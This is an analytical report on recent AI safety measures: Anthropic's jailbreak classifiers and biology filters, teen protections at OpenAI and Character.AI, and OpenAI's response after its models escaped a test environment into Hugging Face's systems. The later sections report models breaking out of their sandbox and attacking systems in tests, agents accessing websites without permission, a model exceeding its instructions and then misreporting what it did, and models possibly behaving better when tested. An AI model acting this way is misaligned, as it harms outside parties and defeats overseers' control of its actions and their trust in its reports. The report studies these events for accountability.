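| Extra computing to run the model | – | 23.7% |

Anthropic concentrates on preventing universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. Suppose an attacker needs ten answers, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of getting past the filter. The chance of getting all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because if it works for one question it will probably work for the rest.

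In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a much cheaper successor. It screens every conversation with a very simple classifier, called a linear probe, and passes only the suspicious ones to a more expensive system. The probe estimates the probability that a conversation is harmful as

p = σ(w·a + b)

where a is a list of numbers that the model has already computed while writing its reply, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Because the model has already done most of the work, the probe costs almost nothing.

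The new system needed about one-fortieth of the computing of a single full-sized classifier, which needed about 50 per cent more than the previous design. If the original 23.7 per cent is a fair starting point, the added computing is now roughly 0.9 per cent (23.7 × 1.5 ÷ 40). In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours without finding a method that got answers to all eight target questions in the detail an unguarded model would give.

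Anthropic's staff ran these tests, which measured how hard the filters are to defeat. The harm the filters prevent also depends on how many people would try to misuse the model and how much it would help them.

### Do models help novices?

Early studies were too small to establish whether language models help people plan biological attacks. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between teams planning an attack with and without a model, but its study had only 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023. Anthropic's own trials, which contributed to the ASL-3 decision, found a notable benefit from using a model, but such trials typically had only eight to ten participants.

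The largest laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025, just after Anthropic activated ASL-3. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers.

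Only nine people completed the three core tasks, four with AI (5.2 per cent of that group) and five without it (6.6 per cent). People with AI did better on most tasks and got further through the steps, but the difference was not statistically significant for any task in the full sample. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about 0.75 to 2.6 times. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

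Because the classifiers were off, the trial gives some idea of what Anthropic's filters were preventing in 2025. If the models barely helped novices finish the work, blocking the models' answers would have prevented little harm by novices that year.

Computer-based tasks gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. Despite the safeguards, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses. This is weak evidence against ASL-3, because only 11 per cent used Opus 4 and the filters target long weapons projects, not individual test questions. The study also had only 57 participants.

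In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Amazon researchers Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues tested whether an unreleased model helped people with limited technical training plan simulated attacks. Participants worked with or without the model, and experts graded the plans without knowing which had used AI. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an existing plan.

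| Weapon | AI-assisted plans whose instructions experts rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Estimated chance of mass casualties | Material improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 2.6% | No |
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 11% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 21% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | Not assessed | No |

The probabilities are experts' guesses about plans that nobody carried out. Amazon added safeguards, and when it repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the limits for radiological weapons.

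Experts disagree most about the laboratory trial. Some take it as proof that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain only by doing the work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, attribute part of the failure to the models. They read participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks from one task, assembling pieces of DNA. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle. But only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 41 per cent of those 29 succeeded.

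People who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so better advice might not have brought everyone up to 41 per cent. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills anyway. They too work at SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks.

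Researchers who test novices may be studying the wrong people. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with some university training in biology could benefit more from AI, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. By August 2026 Anthropic had stopped describing the need for safeguards as uncertain. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company's newer model could give a malicious user significant help that they could not find elsewhere. The filters therefore probably came before novices could gain much from the models, but the filters have become more useful since.

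### The cost to biologists

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it greatly widened its filters. Anthropic said blocking a narrow set of weapons-related requests might no longer be enough, because models could now do more scientific work and well-resourced groups might try to use them. Fable 5 therefore passed most questions about biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that involve many separate requests.

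Filters of all kinds, including those against cyberattacks, affected fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions, but biologists could use the new model for hardly any of their work. In August Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's rules and reduced the number of diverted requests by about 85 per cent. Students and doctors benefited most. The company said that Fable 5 was still unsuitable for professional biological research and drug development, because it continued to divert questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules.

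Harmful and useful biology can look the same. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the germ that causes the disease they want to prevent, and those who developed the blood pressure drug captopril isolated toxic components of snake venom. AI companies therefore cannot always determine a user's intent by filtering on the request alone.

Anthropic's approach is to vet users. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says that Fable 5.2 keeps strong biology safeguards and that research organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. Vetting works best for established institutions. In 2025, Anthropic's exemptions required an existing relationship with the company and a record of following its rules, which a new laboratory might not have.

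### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so users can run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot filter their conversations, close their accounts or withdraw the model. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can retrain it to comply.

The American company Reflection AI released such a model, Beam, in November 2026. According to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and answers 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. The 18.5 per cent of harmless requests that Beam does not answer is not comparable with the 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic flagged by Anthropic's system, because Beam's figures cover many kinds of harm and developers often choose difficult borderline cases for such tests.

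Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit what Anthropic and OpenAI can achieve alone. Filters on Claude prevent an attack only if the attacker cannot get equally good help elsewhere. Filters are therefore most useful on models well ahead of the best open-weight ones, and become less useful as open-weight models catch up.

### Does dread explain the priority?

Dread may have helped, but it does not explain why Anthropic started with biology. People also dread nuclear, chemical and radiological weapons, and the first ASL-3 filters covered none of them. The choice also did not match the public's priorities. In the October 2025 message test, Americans responded more to messages about jobs and children than to warnings about weapons of mass destruction.

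Expected harm is a better explanation, though nobody can calculate it confidently. In Amazon's study, AI improved biological plans least, but every scenario with a casualty target used the same minimum of 100 casualties, whereas a contagious disease could kill millions. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in 100,000, it adds ten expected deaths a year, and if the increase is one in 1,000, it adds 1,000. The studies of novices cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, so a company could reasonably pay for protection even without public pressure.

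Governments share the concern. In their 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, American intelligence agencies say that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. A company that wants to influence regulation or sell to governments has reason to take such warnings seriously. Official interest is hard to separate from expected harm as a motive for safeguards, because officials worry about these weapons for the harm they could do.

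Other signs suggest that Anthropic's staff believe the danger is real. The company developed the classifiers under commitments it first published in 2023, and activated them before its tests had shown they were needed. In 2026 it restricted its best model in biology and medicine, where it thinks AI can do the most good. A company interested only in appearances could have chosen safeguards that sacrificed less. But Anthropic would also suffer badly if someone used Claude in an attack, so it may have acted out of self-interest as well as conviction.

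Companies could also filter requests for help with biological weapons more easily than most misuse. Few customers need instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen, and an attacker needs many detailed answers. Fraud is harder to filter because a fraudster may need only one persuasive email, which could also come from an honest business. Filtering biology requests became harder when Anthropic tried to cover professional biology, where harmful and harmless work overlap.

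Anthropic and OpenAI also publish threat reports about scams and other operations they have disrupted, but these reports describe individual cases and do not compare spending on different kinds of misuse. There is no good evidence that work on biological weapons took money or staff from work on fraud.

Anthropic's work on cyberattacks suggests that the company does not reserve its strongest filters for the most dreaded hazards. Cyberattacks are common, and many criminals commit them for money. Fable 5 launched with cyberattack filters that stopped it from making any progress on the company's test attacks, though nobody was trying to evade the filters in those tests. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers in part of its safeguards work by moving staff from other teams. Expected harm and ease of filtering explain this pattern better than dread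 does, because Anthropic extended its filters as its models became more capable of causing damage.

The filters also let Anthropic release Fable 5 sooner. The company says waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Wei Dai had warned that solving well-understood problems could lead to earlier releases. Whether the earlier release increased the overall risk depends on what other dangers Fable 5 posed and whether Anthropic would have used the extra time to address them.

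## Parental controls and age limits after teenage suicides

When Anthropic and OpenAI began filtering requests about biological weapons, nobody had shown that a chatbot had helped anyone make one. Protections for teenagers came later, after families had sued two companies over their children's deaths. Suicide kills people one at a time, so it isn't catastrophic in the way the most dreaded hazards are. But children were one of the two most compelling themes in the October 2025 test of messages about AI.

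The companies introduced parental controls and age limits, and changed how their models reply to people in distress. Families that use parental controls can see them. Users notice an age limit when it affects them, but they don't see how the company estimates their age. Parents mostly can't see the changes to a model's replies, because they see neither the conversations nor the model's training.

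### The lawsuits and what followed

In 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports her allegation that a chatbot drew him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. The main events after that were:

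| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, orders seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children |
| 16 September 2025 | Bereaved parents testify to a Senate subcommittee, and OpenAI announces plans to predict users' ages |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes figures on users in crisis |
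| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s within a month |
| January 2026 | OpenAI starts to apply age prediction |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI announces ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter default settings |
| 30 October 2026 | OpenAI announces new limits on violent content and promises a safety report |

### What parents can control

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* explains that the controls start once a teenager accepts a parent's invitation to connect their accounts. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as voice and image generation. OpenAI also alerts parents if its systems detect signs of a serious risk such as self-harm. Teenagers can disconnect the accounts at any time, but The Decoder reports that their parents are notified if they do.

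OpenAI has not said how many families have linked their accounts, a gap that Torney and Radesky note in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. They write that most families don't understand or adopt parental controls on social media. For example, Snapchat's chief executive told the Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 of the roughly 20 million American teenagers on the service, or 2 per cent, had linked their accounts to a parent's.

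Some parents may see no need for parental controls because they don't know their child uses generative AI. In a survey by the Family Online Safety Institute, 27 per cent of American parents said their child had used it in the past week, while 38 per cent of children said they had (Сизов, 2026, *ChatGPT проникає глибше в домогосподарства*).

The most detailed independent test of the alerts is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, which the child advocacy group Common Sense Media published in October 2026. Testers set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They discussed suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder explicitly, for between five minutes and an hour. No parent received an alert, but an account with weeks of such conversations produced two, both within an hour. The testers concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's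 history than on how serious a message is.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) takes its headline figure from the account with the longer history. Two alerts is less alarming than it sounds, because all 450 prompts came from one account and a single alert may be enough for a parent to step in. The lack of alerts from the new accounts is more worrying.

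OpenAI disputed the test, saying that linking accounts can take several hours because it checks the parent's identity, and that much of the testing may have ended before the controls were active. The testers replied that some of their accounts had been linked for more than three hours, but did not say how many. If there were six, and the system alerts parents in 40 per cent of such cases, the chance of seeing no alerts would be 0.6⁶, or about 5 per cent. The test is therefore good evidence that the system does not work nearly every time, but it cannot show how often the system fails.

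More alerts could put some children in danger by telling an abusive parent about a private conversation. One of the testers' invented teenagers lived with an abusive father. But alerts can be much faster. In the Institute's earlier tests of specialist mental health apps for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

OpenAI reports that in nearly half of the teenage conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Without a comparison group, this is weak evidence of the reminders' effect, because many of those conversations would have ended anyway. The Youth AI Safety Institute saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, and none in three-hour sessions that testers had split across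 several chats.

### Estimating a user's age

Default protections for teenagers work only if a company knows who the teenagers are. OpenAI's age prediction uses the age users give, how old their account is, when they are active and what they talk about. In September 2025 the company said it would use the under-18 version when it was unsure of a user's age, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Parents Track Kids' ChatGPT Activity*. Adults wrongly classified as teenagers can prove their age through an outside company, Persona.

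Such a system can miss teenagers or misclassify adults, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18. The figures below are invented:

| Setting | Teenagers identified | Teenagers missed | Adults treated as teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of teenagers, misclassifies 5% of adults | 90 | 10 | 45 |
| Catches 97% of teenagers, misclassifies 15% of adults | 97 | 3 | 135 |

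With the more cautious setting, most people in the teenage version would be adults. Those adults may complain or leave, whereas a teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult is unlikely to report the error. A company therefore has a commercial reason to tolerate errors of the second kind.

OpenAI has not published the data outsiders would need to check its error rates. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested whether ChatGPT would detect teenagers using accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers posing as young teenagers entered about 1,000 prompts about middle school, puberty and needing lifts from their parents. Some told ChatGPT they were 13, and it acknowledged their age in its replies. OpenAI did not move any of the accounts to the teenage version.

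A week may be too short to test a system that relies partly on patterns of use, and a few accounts are too few to establish an error rate. Missing an age that the user has stated is harder to excuse. OpenAI said on 30 October that it had strengthened the system so that it keeps checking for new signals (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

Character.AI adopted a stricter limit, first restricting minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day and planning to end it for them altogether by 25 November 2025. A ban protects the minors it reaches even if the model's replies are poor. But fewer than a tenth of the company's users said they were under 18, and a ban also has to reach minors who lied about their age. There is no good evidence on how many minors stopped using chatbots and how many switched to another one.

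### How models reply to people in crisis

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This was a serious weakness because a person in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI launched parental controls a month later, it was also routing emotional conversations to more restrictive models. In October, it updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's main model at the time, to respond better to people in crisis.

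OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. That is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. ABC7 San Francisco's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9 per cent of the time. That figure comes from a test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, so it does not describe ordinary use. The updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91 per cent of the test conversations, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models remained more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations.

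OpenAI designed these tests itself, but outsiders also saw some improvement. In August 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as vulnerable teenagers and judged more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses to be dangerous. In November, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but still missed warning signs of conditions such as eating disorders and psychosis. The two groups used different prompts, so comparing their results can't show how much the chatbots improved.

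Replies can also get worse. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of them called for a hotline, a professional or another medical resource. The share of replies that named a crisis hotline changed as follows:

| Subject of the prompt | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
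| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |

Other results were less discouraging. The share of replies that offered any of these resources fell only from 77 to 74 per cent, and for suicide and self-harm it stayed at 88 per cent. The share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 per cent. The clinicians who reviewed the replies judged much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT generally refused to provide methods of self-harm.

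The most troubling change was that ChatGPT asked far fewer questions. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained at least one, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13 per cent did. The launch may not have caused the drop, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests. Parents would have had no way to notice the drop, whatever its cause.

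### Did the hidden changes prevent more harm?

Nobody has published evidence on whether any of these measures reduced suicides or self-harm, so they can only be compared by how many people each reaches. Among 1,000 teenagers in crisis who use ChatGPT, the parents of eight would receive an alert if 2 per cent had linked accounts, as on Snapchat, and alerts worked 40 per cent of the time. If the model's failure rate fell from 23 to 9 per cent, as in OpenAI's test, 140 more teenagers would receive an adequate reply. For alerts to do as much good overall, each would have to prevent about 17 times as much harm as a better reply.

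An alert to a parent might sometimes prevent harm that a better reply from the chatbot would not, because the parent can stay with the child and call a doctor, while a teenager can ignore even a very good reply. The figures also come from different companies and from unusually difficult test conversations. But parental controls depend on families opting in, whereas better replies also reach adults, and teenagers whose parents don't know they use ChatGPT. The hidden changes to ChatGPT's replies therefore probably prevented more harm than the controls did.

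There is little sign that work on the visible controls displaced the hidden work, since OpenAI introduced both in the same few weeks. Both kinds of measure still had weaknesses in 2026. One advantage of the visible features was that testers could compare them with OpenAI's promises. After the Institute shared its draft, OpenAI updated a help page to explain that alerts start only about three hours after accounts are linked.

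OpenAI would probably have done some of the hidden safety work without the outcry over Adam Raine's death. It released GPT-5 almost three weeks before his parents sued, and later said the model gave over 25 per cent fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than the earlier GPT-4o. But the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death had been public since 2024, so OpenAI already knew about the legal risk. The routing of emotional conversations and the October update both came after the Raine lawsuit, and public attention may well have sped them up.

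### Courts, regulators and public fear

The timing of the visible measures points more clearly to legal and political pressure. OpenAI launched parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and announced age prediction on the day of the Senate hearing. Character.AI announced its ban the day after two senators proposed a law against AI companions for minors, and mentioned both news reports and questions from regulators. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI was facing several lawsuits when it launched the teenage version.

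Such cases can cost companies billions of dollars. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, to settle claims that it had designed them to addict children. As in the worked example, the threat of damages should encourage hidden work that prevents harm. Lawsuits can also encourage visible work, because a company in court wants to show that it took precautions.

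Public fear is hard to separate from pressure by courts, legislators and regulators. Legislators respond to worried parents, and a lawsuit brings a death to national attention. But the lawsuits and hearings gave companies specific dates to respond to, while opinion polls show no sudden rise in fear of chatbots. Fear may have made action politically necessary, and courts and regulators may have determined its timing.

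OpenAI's latest measures address mass shootings, bombings and other violence, a more dreaded danger. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, is about such violence, and on 30 October OpenAI promised a Community Safety Report on the subject, with the first edition due in early 2027. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if a question seems harmless. It will also give users of any age less detail about past mass attacks, and will be able to end a chat if someone seems fixated on violence.

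OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier, it had estimated that more than a million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning. The gap does not prove that OpenAI has its priorities wrong, because the two figures measure different things and one mass attack can kill many people. OpenAI's system cards, which report a model's tests and risks, now include results on self-harm among under-18s, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). But OpenAI has not published regular figures on missed alerts or missed teenagers, which would better help parents judge whether its protections work.

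### Character.AI's bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026, almost a year after announcing its ban, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. It told the court that high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" had contributed to its shortage of cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it hoped to sell the business and would close the platform if it couldn't find a suitable buyer. It expected the sale process to finish by the end of November or early December.

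The ban did not save Character.AI, but its failure is weak evidence that visible measures fail to protect companies in general. Character.AI acted about a year after the first lawsuit, and a ban cannot remove liability for harm that families say had already happened. The business was also expensive to run. OpenAI took visible measures too and faces similar lawsuits, but it has far more revenue to pay for its defence, so its survival does not prove that those measures work.

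The ban may have added to Character.AI's financial problems by driving away users, though the company did not blame it in the filing. The ban would have had the best chance of protecting the company if introduced before the deaths, when there was much less public pressure for it.

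## OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens and revealed that it had paused part of its AI training to make its own research safer. Nobody outside the company could observe the pause, whereas families could try the teen version.

The pause followed an accident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models left a test environment and entered the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Over the next four months, OpenAI tightened its security, delayed one model, shelved another, and called for new laws and shared limits on AI development. Pollsters found widespread fear of AI that September, but OpenAI had already done much of this work by then, most of it hidden from the public.

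### What OpenAI did and when people found out

Much of the response concerned Astra, a powerful unreleased OpenAI model that had no part in the break-in. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, calls the most dangerous level of capability "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, described the pauses.

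| Date in 2026 | What happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI pauses some research work after the break-in, including two weeks of training on models meant for release | Partly by 30 July, in detail on 18 August |
| 28 July | Employees of several AI companies publish a letter about slowing AI development | Same day |
| 7 August | OpenAI extends monitoring to all of Astra's work with software tools and pauses Astra work that falls short of new security rules | Same day, but the computing cost of about 20% only on 18 August |
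| 18 August | OpenAI says it will rewrite the Preparedness Framework and that its largest planned training run is on hold | Same day |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run | 1 September |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited group | Same day |
| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety requirements | Same day |
| September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | 30 November |
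| 18–30 September | Pollsters report widespread worry about AI | Same days |
| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company publishes guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough | Same day |
| 9 November | OpenAI introduces Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads | Same day |
| 23 November | OpenAI's chief scientist proposes limits for the whole industry | Same day |
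| 30 November | Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may surpass people | Same day |

OpenAI took its July and August measures and called for mandatory requirements before the September polls, so the polls cannot have prompted these actions. Public fear could still have done so, because many Americans were already worried about AI in March.

The hidden measures came before most of the public proposals. OpenAI chose when to tell the public about these measures. Altman had said by 30 July that the break-in had forced a pause in training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but OpenAI did not explain the pause's length and scope until the middle of August. It did not disclose the September pause for about two months.

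OpenAI's posts made its hidden safety measures only partly visible. Readers knew that the company claimed to have isolated its research systems, but they could not test the isolation or confirm that a run had stopped.

### The monitoring that was missing

Before the breach, OpenAI had monitored some of its internal work but not the model that caused most of the trouble. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI said it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that the company had some chance to correct this mistake in time.

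Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own tests, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). By then Hugging Face had gone to the police.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the safeguards on the company's public products at the time would probably have prevented the accident. Those products therefore had protection that an internal research model lacked. This is what one would expect if companies put too little effort into safety work that the public can't see. But there is also a technical reason for the difference, because researchers may have to test a model without its usual safeguards to learn what it can do. They then need some other protection, and OpenAI's was inadequate.

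There is no good evidence that OpenAI had neglected internal monitoring in favor of parental controls or other visible measures. Constantin reports that the company dissolved its preparedness team in July, which is a more direct reason to doubt its attention to severe risks, though the staff may have continued that work elsewhere in the company.

The new monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it monitors. The increase in the company's total computing is smaller. If monitored work made up 30 per cent of the total, the total would rise by 6 per cent (0.3 × 20). Even so, the monitoring is a recurring expense that customers don't see, and it slows research down.

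### Did the new measures make accidents less likely?

The most encouraging results come from tests, based on the accident, in which OpenAI gave a model an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Astra never tried to attack them, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that had taken part in the break-in, tried in 56 per cent of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards.

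A result of zero does not rule out misbehaviour. For example, if Astra would misbehave in 3 per cent of situations like those tested, the chance of seeing no attempts in 100 tests would still be about 5 per cent (0.97¹⁰⁰). A model may also behave better because it recognises a test, as OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card.

The system card also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks are more like everyday work than a trap is, so the smaller improvement is probably a better guide to ordinary use.

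Neither result measures what the pauses or the extra monitoring achieved. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running research projects, some of which must have begun before the accident. It has not published how many harmful actions the monitoring has stopped.

More incidents came to light in the autumn. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had spent two months posting on a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Before the September pause, an agent had also exposed users' images and models had entered government websites without permission, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch article.

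Some of this activity may have started before the August controls were in place, so it does not prove that the controls failed. Better monitoring can also reveal incidents that a company would previously have missed. But OpenAI stopped training again, so it evidently did not think the August measures were enough.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had scrapped the release after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying the model "didn’t quite meet the bar". Tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and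 then inaccurately describe what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

The test results are enough to explain this decision, although it came in the middle of the September polls and is therefore the best candidate for a measure prompted by public fear. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions is a poor product even for customers who don't fear AI, and OpenAI had just learned how much trouble such behaviour could cause.

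Public fear may have made it easier for OpenAI to shelve the model, because another accident would have hurt the company more. It is harder to argue that OpenAI did it to impress people, because the company could have delayed an unreleased model without telling anyone, and the news first appeared in a newspaper.

Shelving a model prevents the harm its users would have done or suffered, but it does less to prevent accidents inside the company, where staff can still run the model. The unreleased model in the Hugging Face case was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, and the company responded by deactivating it and restricting access.

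OpenAI continued with at least one other model in the same generation. Its *Safety* page lists a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, published on 26 October.

### The accident and the company's own rules

OpenAI gave differing accounts of its motives on 18 August. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Mia Glaese, its head of research, said that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent something similar from happening again, according to a CNN report quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*.

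The dates support Glaese's explanation of the July measures, since OpenAI began pausing work immediately after the accident. Astra's test results better explain the August measures. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any Critical model, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and announced new controls the next day.

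A comparison with Anthropic also points to causes specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, and the public distrusted AI companies as a group. Yet Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. If public fear had been the main cause, it should have affected both companies. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's accident was more notorious. Anthropic also later revealed that it had delayed training a new model for six weeks, though it said no accident was involved.

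OpenAI's rules are less firm than they appear. Its leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that oversees the framework, subject to oversight by a board committee. Fortune (2025) reported that the same version of the framework allowed OpenAI to consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

Rewriting the framework just as a model reached its highest level could therefore weaken the rules as well as strengthen them. OpenAI said it wanted to cover training more fully and go beyond the existing document. It also applied the old rules to Astra before releasing it, rather than using the rewrite to avoid them.

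### Pressure from employees and governments

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI development. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their successors faster than people can understand or control them. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

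akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserved a copy of that day's list, which had 1,134 signatures. Anthropic's employees supplied 533 of them and OpenAI's 330. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison. Pachocki signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

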